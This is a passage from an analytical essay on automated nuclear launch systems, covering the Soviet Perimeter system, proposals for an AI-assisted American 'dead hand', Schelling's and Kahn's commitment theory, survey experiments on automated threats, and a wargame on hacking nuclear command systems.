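Podvig concludes that the command system never operated in an automatic mode, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Blair described an automated system in 1993 but by 2007 was calling it "semi-automatic". The journalist David Hoffman reported that three duty officers would decide whether to launch, and that the Soviets had drawn up a fully automatic version but thought it crazy. Lowther and McGiffin still describe a Perimeter in which lost contact leads to the launch of the command missiles, with no officers in between. Most of the evidence about the Soviet-era system contradicts this account, but hardly anyone outside Russia can know whether it is true of today's system.

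If officers do decide, Perimeter moves the human decision to them rather than removing it. This is conditional predelegation: leaders give authority to people they expect to survive, who can use it only after bombs have gone off and the General Staff has stopped communicating. An enemy could still try to kill or frighten these officers, but it would have to reach them in a bunker reportedly under a mountain in the Urals.

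We do not know how freely those officers could use their own judgment. By the time authority reached them, they would have had strong reasons to believe the war was real. But they could still notice things that no sensor was built to measure, such as ordinary radio broadcasts from a city that was supposed to be gone. The people who designed Soviet command procedures cared about this sort of error, and aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

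### A reason to wait

Perimeter's defenders say it made nuclear war less likely by giving Soviet leaders a reason not to hurry. Yarynich argued that a leader who received a warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The Russian writer Aleksandr Zheleznyakov said Perimeter's purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a leader thinks that a warning has a probability h of being real. Launching at once guarantees retaliation. If the leader waits and the attack is real, there is only a chance s that retaliation still happens. Let V be the loss the leader attaches to an unanswered attack, and C the loss from starting a war over a false alarm. Launching at once looks better when

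h × (1 − s) × V > (1 − h) × C

A leader who dreads the two outcomes equally (V = C) will launch on any warning that seems more than 53 per cent likely to be real if s is 0.1, but only on one that seems more than 91 per cent likely if s is 0.9. A dependable backup therefore makes a leader much harder to rush into launching, and a false alarm much less likely to start a war.

The machine calms the leader here only by raising s, so anything else that raises s, such as a submarine at sea with a usable order on board, would work just as well.

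It is harder to show that Perimeter calmed anyone, because Soviet leaders had adopted a policy of waiting well before it existed. Podvig traces the policy to a high-level commission that began work in the late 1960s to settle a quarrel among missile designers. The commission recommended a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation after the attack had landed. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on strategic programmes at the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, told Podvig that no order to launch could go out before the first explosions. Perimeter may have made the policy of waiting easier to trust.

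Surikov's testimony complicates even this, because he told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first. He said that well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces. The two accounts can't both be right about the plan. If Surikov was right about the leaders' doubts, they thought s was low, and a backup would help most in that case, provided that they trusted it.

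One story suggests why a Soviet leader might have welcomed a way to put off the decision. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), generals at a 1972 exercise briefed Leonid Brezhnev on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

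The preliminary command does not launch anything, so, as Podvig notes, the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high. This is also a drawback, because leaders might send it in crises in which they would never have ordered a launch. Each time they did, a few officers would have conditional authority to order one.

### The trouble with a secret deterrent

The obvious objection to Perimeter is that a system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. In the earlier numerical example, an attacker who put the chance of retaliation at 0.07 struck, while one who put it at 0.86 held back. A secret backup raises the real chance of retaliation but not the attacker's estimate of it. An attacker with a low estimate therefore still strikes, the other side retaliates, and both countries are destroyed.

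According to Podvig, the Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States. Belyakov's 1985 paper, however, proposed that the leadership activate the automatic system in a crisis, and added in brackets "with a notification to the adversary".

Lowther and McGiffin give a different history, in which the United States became aware of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If that is right, Perimeter protected the leaders once the Americans knew about it. But Blair's account reached American newspaper readers only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it is much less clear what American planners knew before then.

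A secret system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but it can still calm a country's own leaders, because that effect depends on what they believe. Publicity might not have made the Soviet system a deterrent either. Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed a Soviet explanation, since they were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Once a system is public, officials can also use it to make threats. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand online, and in response Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

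### An American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system comes from Adam Lowther, a deterrence scholar, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel. In their 2019 article, they describe the time pressure from hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles as the latest step in a trend that began when missiles replaced Soviet bombers, which needed hours to reach the United States.

The article considers more options than its title suggests, including a force that can absorb a surprise attack and a policy of striking first on intelligence that an attack is coming. Lowther and McGiffin say that which option the United States picks is not their primary concern, and they concede that AI may ease the time problem only "to a small degree". Still, the option they develop is a system in which the president decides ahead of time how to answer each kind of attack, and AI detects the attack, selects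 the response and directs the forces.

Lowther and McGiffin added detail to the design in 2024. Soon after an election, the new president goes through a comprehensive set of possible attacks with advisers and chooses a response to each. Staff enter these choices into the system. In manual mode, the president gives the order, while in automatic mode the system matches the attack to the closest scenario and authorises the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary that any strike would now trigger an automatic response.

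They stress that the AI would only interpret sensor data and that the president would still make the choices, a division they borrow from software that the Naval Postgraduate School developed for uncrewed vessels. They also reject any use of general artificial intelligence. The manual mode includes a sensible idea, since presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would otherwise first face the decision during an attack. But the automatic mode is still automated launch, because the president has chosen a reply to an imagined attack, and a machine decides whether a real one has happened and which imagined attack it resembles.

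Perimeter waits for explosions, while the American system's automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight. This difference, which Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, matters more than the AI. Lowther and McGiffin could add a rule that warheads must land first, which would make false alarms from the sensors much less dangerous. But a system that waits for warheads to land gains little from deciding in seconds, so the argument that leaders have less and less time to decide would no longer support it. It would serve only as a backup in case the president is dead, and it would compete with cheaper backups.

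Giving the adversary notice can solve the problem of secrecy, but only if the adversary believes the notice and also believes that the United States isn't preparing to attack. A president who announces during a crisis that nuclear forces have switched to automatic control may appear to be preparing for war.

### What the critics answered

The published replies by Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, both address the 2019 version. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. A hypersonic glider on a long flight path is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time, even though its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can reach ports but not a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from a submarine are a real threat, but that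 threat has existed for decades.

This is persuasive against the claim that something has recently gone badly wrong. It is weaker against the bottleneck argument, because an old danger can still be unsolved. O'Brien concedes that one could argue Washington was, is and will remain vulnerable to cruise missiles. He answers that dispersing the leaders to several fixed and mobile sites gave enough redundancy in the Cold War, when the threat was no smaller. That answer depends on how good the backup arrangements are and has little to do with Russian weapons.

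O'Brien's other main point was that information becomes unreliable in wartime, when an automated system would need it most. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, conventional attacks may destroy the sensors and communication lines. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien replied that Go players always know where the pieces are. A system that reacts strongly to missing data may launch by mistake, while one designed to tolerate gaps may fail to respond to a real attack, which would make it no better than the people it replaced.

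The strongest published objection to the automatic mode is that a conventional attack on radars and relay stations looks very much like the start of a nuclear one. Perimeter would face the same problem because it treats silence from Moscow as a sign that the leaders are dead, but its designers also required evidence of nuclear explosions.

Horowitz raised different objections in an interview with Field. No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers would have to train warning software entirely on simulated attacks. Horowitz also worried about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Field cites a study in which pilots said they would never trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but then trusted one on its own in a simulator. This concern applies only to the manual mode, where a president has minutes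 to consider a recommended response on a screen, because no person reviews the response in automatic mode.

Horowitz expected the United States not to build the system mainly because the government is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, so it can tolerate a loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed out that a second strike means accepting a first one that kills many Americans. But an automated launch doesn't stop the incoming missiles either. Once they are in the air, it can save American lives only by destroying weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. Its other benefit is deterrence, which it strengthens only if the enemy doubts that submarines would retaliate.

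Horowitz's answer leaves a gap, because weapons that survive an attack are useless unless an order to use them gets through. O'Brien suggested filling it with mobile command posts, spare communication links, letters of instruction on submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay aloft for longer. He also objected on moral grounds that nobody can hold a computer accountable for a decision to kill millions, which would remain true even if the machine deterred attacks perfectly.

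### Survivable forces and orders left in advance

The usual alternative to firing weapons quickly is to protect them, and a state that aims only to guarantee terrible retaliation can lose most of its force and still succeed. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack. The military calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders therefore did not feel that they had to fire their missiles before an attack destroyed them.

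In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began making its silo-based missiles tough enough to launch while warheads were landing nearby. That shortened the delay, but the launch order still had to wait for the first explosions. Russian doctrine now allows launch on warning, which may be a real option or may be meant to worry an attacker. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same, because Russia's geography still gives its leaders very little warning.

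Lowther and McGiffin give mobile missiles as an example of an American force built to absorb a surprise attack. They object that building such a force would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and that the leaders might still die in the attack. The objection about cost isn't decisive, since the United States already has submarines that would survive. The objection about the leaders is harder to answer, and any solution involves somebody leaving instructions.

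Predelegation, or authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, is the oldest solution. Eisenhower approved an American policy in 1957, and by the end of 1959 the most senior commanders had detailed instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad if there was no time to get a decision from the president. Under the instructions, this was an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president.

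Invented numbers can illustrate both the benefit and the risk of predelegation. Suppose the president has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a decapitation strike. If four commanders in separate places also hold launch authority, and each has an even chance of surviving, the chance that someone can give the order rises to 94 per cent. But if each commander also has a one in a thousand chance of using that authority by mistake in any crisis, together they add about four false launches per thousand crises. In the earlier break-even example, automation did more harm than good if it added more than three. Predelegation with the same deterrent effect would therefore also do more harm than good.

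Instructions written in advance can also be badly wrong for the war that actually happens. Until October 1968, American instructions for what to do if the president was dead or missing provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this was dangerous, and Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response. A president filling in scenarios for Lowther and McGiffin's system could make the same kind of mistake, and in automatic mode no commander would be there to notice it.

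Britain's letters of last resort, kept in safes on its submarines, leave the choice with the prime minister without forcing a quick decision. Each new prime minister writes them on taking office, and officials destroy them unread when he or she leaves. The reported options are to retaliate, to hold fire, to let the submarine's commander decide, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that the government is gone, which can take days, and by then it will be clear if the alarm was false.

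Since nobody else knows what the letter orders, an enemy has to guess. That uncertainty is enough to deter an attack if the submarine is safe. An enemy who thinks there is an even chance that the letter orders retaliation, and a 90 per cent chance that the missiles work, would put the chance of retaliation at 45 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent threshold in the earlier example.

O'Brien suggested that the United States could simply copy the British letter. The letter works because a British crew can fire without a code from London, whereas an American crew needs codes that arrive with the order. To copy the letter, the navy would have to put those codes on board, and a submarine's officers could then start a war without the president.

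| Remedy | Who decides if the leader is dead | Does it wait for explosions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | Senior commanders | Not necessarily | More people can start a war |
| Letter of last resort | The prime minister, in advance, and sometimes the submarine's commander | In practice, yes | The crew must be able to fire without a code from outside |
| Perimeter, on most accounts | Duty officers in a bunker | Yes | Leaders must switch it on before they die |
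| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | The president, in advance; a machine identifies the attack | No | A sensor or software error can cause a launch |
| Dispersed or airborne command posts | The president or a lawful successor | Not necessarily | The survivors must establish who is in charge and reach the forces |
| Submarines or mobile missiles alone | Nobody | They can wait | Someone must still send an order |

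An automated launch system adds little to a state's ability to retaliate if the state has missile submarines at sea and someone outside the capital can give a valid launch order. A state without survivable forces has more to fear from an attack that kills or cuts off its leaders, but automation would require sensors, computers and communication links that could survive the attack. A state able to build those could probably also protect a few officers with the authority to order a launch.

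None of the human arrangements can guarantee that survivors will choose to fire. A prime minister may have left a letter ordering the submarine to hold back, and officers in a bunker may see no point in destroying another country after their own has been ruined. An enemy might hope for such restraint, and only a machine that nobody can stop would remove that hope.

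## Threats that no leader can call off

An enemy that attacks a country but spares its cities may hope that the country's leader won't retaliate for fear of losing them. The same fear weakens every nuclear threat against a country that can strike back with nuclear weapons, including threats made to protect an ally or to keep conquered land.

The proposed solution is to make backing down impossible. Much of the theory comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which draws many of its examples from ordinary bargaining. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to go higher won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which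 is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The refusal is therefore genuine, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. A launch system that a general or an engineer can switch off has the same weakness. An enemy would have to frighten that person instead of the president.

### The game of chicken

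*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares a nuclear confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The table gives invented values for the four outcomes, with A's result first in each pair.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A holds firm | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

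If A thinks B will yield with probability y, A's expected result is 10y − 100(1 − y) from holding firm and −10(1 − y) from yielding. Holding firm is better only if y is above 0.9. B faces the same calculation, so each side tries to look stubborn, but neither can easily prove that it is, because both know how bad a collision would be.

Now suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the window and B sees it happen. B knows that A can no longer swerve, so B must choose between swerving (−10) and crashing (−100). B swerves, and A wins 10 because it gave up its own ability to swerve.

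Governments can make it harder for themselves to back down by making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, keeping missiles on high alert, or giving launch authority to officers in the field. In each case, someone must still decide to fire and may decide not to. An automated launch system comes closer to removing that choice, because it fires when its conditions are met, whether or not anyone gains by it. People must still design the system and switch it on, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge, and they may be able to override it.

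### What a commitment needs

A threat that no leader can call off works only if the other side can see the commitment, believes it, and is still able to yield. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see it happen. Secrecy was a serious handicap for the Soviet Perimeter system for the same reason.

The hardest part of making such a threat is getting the enemy to believe it. Leaders dislike giving up control over large decisions, so an enemy has reason to doubt an announcement that one of them has handed nuclear launch to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government is very unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the source code, because the enemy might find a flaw in it. Closer inspection of the software would make the threat more believable, but it may also make the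 threat easier to defeat.

Other evidence is weaker but may be enough. The government could stage a test, or the leader could make a public announcement that would be damaging to retract. The enemy's spies might intercept messages about the system. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be easier to believe from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war.

B doesn't have to be certain that A's machine exists for the threat to work. Suppose B thinks that a human leader of A would hold firm only 5 per cent of the time. That is below the 10 per cent at which B should yield, so B holds firm. A then announces that a machine controls the response, and B thinks that such a machine would fire 90 per cent of the time. B should now yield if there is even a 6 per cent chance that the announcement is true. This makes a doubtful claim useful, but it also gives every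 government without such a machine a reason to pretend to have one. Once B allows for that, it may put the chance that A is telling the truth below 6 per cent.

A commitment also works only if the opponent has time to back down. Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the last point at which somebody could have prevented a crash. A commitment leaves that chance with the opponent. If the opponent's aircraft are already in the air, or it can no longer recall its orders, the chance has passed and the threat can only make the disaster certain. A program may also finish its work before a government understands what is happening, as trading programs did in the 2010 market crash.

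A country that expects to be threatened can try to commit itself to joining a war before the threat is made. Schelling describes the American troops in Europe as a trip wire, there to convince Soviet leaders that a war would involve the United States whether or not American leaders wanted it to. The British-led NATO force in Estonia can serve a similar purpose. If a country's soldiers are already under fire, an automated threat might come too late to keep that country out of the war.

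### Threats that leave something to chance

Threatening certain nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to make believable and catastrophic if it fails. Schelling showed that a small risk of war can work better. Suppose a target country gains 1 by defying a threat and getting away with it, but loses 99 if war follows. If t is the chance that defiance leads to war, the threat works when

(1 − t) × 1 − t × 99 < 0

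which means any t above 1 per cent. A risk of 2 per cent is enough.

The smaller threat is also much better for the country that makes it. Suppose that country gains 1 if the target complies, gets 0 if the target defies it without war, and loses 99 in a war. Some targets will defy any threat, perhaps because they misread it or can't control their own forces. If that happens 10 per cent of the time, a threat of certain war has an expected result of 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9, which is far worse than making no threat. A threat that carries a 2 per cent risk of war if defied has an expected result of about 0.7. This counts against automated launch, because making the response certain makes a failed threat much more damaging.

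For a leader to threaten a 2 per cent chance of war, the uncertainty has to come from something outside the leader's control. If the leader only says "I may fire", the opponent will see that the leader still has a choice and will guess that they won't fire. Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and has a known chance of setting off total war. Its owner can't stop it, and it keeps running until the other side gives in. At 1 per cent a day, the chance of war would reach 7 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after thirty days.

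The box was a thought experiment about real crises, in which alerts, troop movements and small battles can get out of hand even if both governments are careful. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, with two people roped together on it. Unlike someone at the edge of a cliff, who can choose whether to jump, either of them may fall while trying not to and drag the other down.

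Such a risk puts pressure on an opponent only if yielding reduces it. Schelling observed that a threat of destruction needs a matching promise of safety for those who comply. In one example, a driver whose passenger pulls a gun speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the passenger throws the gun out of the window, but they may crash before the passenger has time to obey. With the values above, a threat is worth making only if the chance of destruction despite compliance is below 1 per cent. An automated launch system that might mistake a flock of birds for an air raid adds danger whether the opponent yields or holds firm, which weakens the reason to yield.

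### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automated commitment in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an excerpt reprinted in *Air Force Magazine*, describes a $10 billion device that could destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

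The doomsday machine looks ideal for deterring a direct attack, because no Soviet leader could frighten the Americans out of retaliating if no American had to make that decision. According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. The machine does well on the first three and, at Kahn's price, perhaps on cost, but it does terribly on control.

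Kahn described the machine in order to reject it, though popular accounts sometimes treat him as its advocate. A government has to ask what happens if deterrence fails, and with this machine a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A coding error could cause such a failure. An opponent might also regard building the machine as the most provocative act short of an attack. Kahn would still object if leaders had a reliable off switch, since nobody would pay billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy such a machine.

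Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine" is closer than his Doomsday Machine to what a real state could build. If deterrence fails, each country's weapons automatically destroy the other country. Kahn thought this arrangement had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form, and he worried that some people no longer found it bizarre.

These objections hold even if the machine deters very well. The earlier break-even calculation dealt mainly with the probability of war, but Kahn's point about failure also concerns the size of the disaster. A human government might stop after a limited exchange, or decide that one stray missile was an accident, whereas a machine built to make its threat impossible to stop would carry on.

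### When both sides automate

Kahn also imagined a more ambitious computer that would follow world affairs. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviet Union would rush to build its own computer and publish its own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to own such a machine, so the two governments could not both obey.

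Two automated systems can coexist if both sides can comply with both sets of rules. If the machines fire only after nuclear explosions on their own soil, both sides can comply by not attacking. But a mistaken launch by one system would trigger the other. If each has a 0.3 per cent chance of a false launch in a crisis, the chance of an exchange starting this way is about 0.6 per cent. If people were in charge on one side, they might respond to a single mistaken missile with an angry telephone call instead of a counterattack.

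Systems that guard disputed territory are worse. Suppose A's system will fire unless B's troops leave a province by noon, and B's system will fire if B loses control of that province. If B stays, A's system fires. If B withdraws to avoid this, B's own system fires, because it registers only who holds the province, not why control changed. Human commanders would notice the trap, but perhaps not until both governments had given up the power to change their systems' rules.

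Even governments that see the danger can get into this position through delays in communication. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where each is bound on signing a commitment but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both can sign before either knows that the other has. In the chicken table, committing is worthwhile if the chance that the other side has already committed is below 10 per cent. If each side commits just often enough to leave the other indifferent between committing and not, each does so one time in ten, and both do so in one crisis out of a hundred. If the stakes double, so that winning gains 20 and yielding loses 20, each commits one time in five, and both commit in four crises out of a hundred.

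An unclear red line causes similar trouble even when only one side has a machine. Suppose a government threatens to fire at the first sign of an air attack, and its opponent can't see how the software defines one. The opponent plans to fly a reconnaissance mission, jam some radar, deliver troops by transport aircraft and move air-defence missiles. If each action has a 5 per cent chance of counting as an attack, doing all four has about a 19 per cent chance of triggering a strike. A cautious opponent will keep well back, as the threatener wants, but a less cautious one could cross the line without knowing where it was.

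When people are in charge, a vague threat is also easier to back out of. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment before it destroys them. They look for an excuse, perhaps that the aircraft was off course or that the threat never covered that sort of mission, and a clever opponent will help supply one. An automated launch system removes this chance to back down, and anyone who wants an unbreakable commitment has to remove it deliberately.

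### Three survey experiments

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on people who might be targets of such a threat. Their scenario is set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine formally ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which the NATO treaty obliges Britain to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

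In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the automated version also that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility, and said whether they would support crossing it, which measures whether the threat works.

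| Survey | Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | No; about 39 per cent either way | Yes, by about 9 points | Not significantly |

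In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Support for crossing it remained fairly high, at 42 to 47 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already caused most of the change in opinion.

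Respondents in 2023 read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, from the 2024 surveys because a real system might well have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible to the public. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as in 2023 but was no longer statistically significant. This is roughly what commitment theory would predict if a machine that may have an off switch is a weaker commitment, but one comparison between two surveys can't establish the cause.

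The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. In theory, automation makes people yield by making nuclear use seem more likely. The MPs did not think it more likely, yet they became less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst case. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the surveys tested neither.

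The effect on MPs also looks smaller on closer inspection. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is ten or eleven people, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 on the seven-point scale. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but may also have shown the MPs what the researchers were comparing. Making a nuclear threat explicit seems to have changed their beliefs more than automating it. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after a vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat under human control, and 39 per cent after an automated one.

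In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points and the perceived danger of accidental use even if NATO stayed behind it by over 13. If respondents took both dangers seriously, automation had not made yielding any safer compared with holding firm. This is a problem for Schwartz and Horowitz's argument that fear of a malfunction might help the threatener by making the target keener to back down. Respondents who yielded may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once it had its way. MPs saw little difference in accident risk, at 26 per cent with human control and 28 per cent with automation, possibly because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly.

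Surveys like these measure first reactions to a page of text. The respondents had no advisers, no allies to consult and no soldiers in danger, and they knew that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and most would not take part in the decision. Public opinion still matters because it limits what leaders can do, and an analysis of 162 paired experiments found that elites and the public generally respond in the same way. They differed, however, on the credibility of automated threats.

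In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz report an effect on public opinion of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000, probably from the February 2024 survey. They call the changes "meaningful but modest", which seems right. The surveys show that automation can change opinion in a country under threat, but they do not test the main claim of the bottleneck argument, that automation would deter a nuclear attack by an enemy hoping to kill or frighten a leader.

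### When an aggressor automates

The scenario in these experiments differs from the usual case for automation, because Russia is using the machine to keep what it has just seized. The theory of commitment allows for this, since a threat that no one can call off is equally binding whether the state making it is an aggressor or a defender.

A quick conquest makes the threat easier to design. Schelling distinguished threats that stop an opponent from starting something from threats that force it to act. Preventing an action is easier, because the threatener can set up the threat and leave the opponent to decide whether to trigger it. An invader that has taken a small country in two days needs only this kind of threat. It can switch on a machine that fires only if someone tries to retake the country, leaving NATO with the last clear chance to avoid a nuclear war.

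Offensive nuclear threats have a poor record. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose research Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for much beyond self-defence, because such threats are hard to believe. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence, but the attempt failed. Automation might make offensive threats more believable, which would remove one of the protections weaker or more cautious countries have had against nuclear blackmail.

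The chicken table gives a rough idea of who might be tempted to automate. Suppose that without automation the defender yields half the time and the aggressor backs down the other half. There is no nuclear war, and the aggressor's expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10, or zero. Suppose automation raises the chance that the defender yields to 59 per cent. The aggressor can no longer back down in the other 41 per cent of cases, which end in nuclear war, so its expected result falls to 0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 100, or about −35. Automation would be worth using only if it made the defender yield at least 91 per cent of the time.

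For a leader who expects to lose power or be killed after a defeat, backing down might mean a loss of 85 instead of 10. The threat under human control would then have an expected result of −37.5, slightly worse than that of the automated threat. This fits Schwartz and Horowitz's concern that a leader losing on the battlefield might gamble on automation. It also fits Kahn's explanation that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine because both had too much to lose from upsetting the existing order.

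The calculation is only an illustration, because a nine-point difference in a survey of MPs is not the same as a nine-point change in what Britain would do. But it shows that making an aggressor's threat more credible can make a crisis much less stable. The defender yields more often, but the chance of nuclear war rises from zero to 41 per cent.

The defender may also strike first. A government has more reason to fear an attack that nobody ordered when a machine controls its adversary's missiles, because it can't negotiate with the machine or see its rules. If it believes it could destroy the missiles or their command links before a launch, that fear gives it a new reason to try.

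Schwartz and Horowitz recommend wargames in which NATO practises its response, sanctions against states caught building such systems, and a treaty banning automated launch, although they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. They also advise nuclear states to make their own forces better able to survive an attack. That should reduce the fear of decapitation that leads a state to automate in self-defence, but it would do less to stop a leader who wants automated launch to help hold conquered territory.

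## What players do when their command system can be hacked

The surveys of British MPs and voters measured how people react to someone else's automated threat. A wargame that ran from 2018 to 2020 gave players nuclear forces of their own. Many players learned that an enemy could hack their command system, and a few of them responded by giving up control of the launch decision.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams and describe it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, technical experts from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Indian and Pakistani specialists meeting in Bangkok, graduate students and, online, a former head of state. About 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

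### Four conditions and two crises

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" for about three hours. Its neighbour, "Other State", has equal military power. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, takes over the region and says it will use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

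The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Every team received two cards, one on whether it had a cyber weapon that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and one on whether Other State had such a weapon against it. Players read on both cards, in nearly the same words, that an attack would probably succeed but that nobody knew how long its effects would last. If teams treated the two cards very differently, the reason was probably the players and not the wording.

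Many scholars who write about hacking and nuclear weapons predict that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons will use them early. Others expect the uncertainty to make leaders cautious, and some think the real danger is an attacker who is too sure that the hack will work.

| What the team had | Teams (first, second scenario) | Nuclear alert, first | Nuclear alert, second | Attacked enemy NC3, second | Used nuclear weapons, second |
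|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 30, 26 | 38% | nearly 90% | 92% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 27, 24 | 41% | nearly 90% | 82% | 21% |
| Own weakness only | 30, 23 | 28% | lowest of the four | just over 30%, with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28, 24 | 28% | higher than the row above | just over 30%, with the row above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about eight of the 50 teams with the cyber weapon used them, and none of the 47 teams without it did. If the cyber weapon made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 170, so it is probably not luck. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it is the difference between five teams and three. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is also weak evidence, since chance would produce one that large about one time in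 five.

### The temptation to attack

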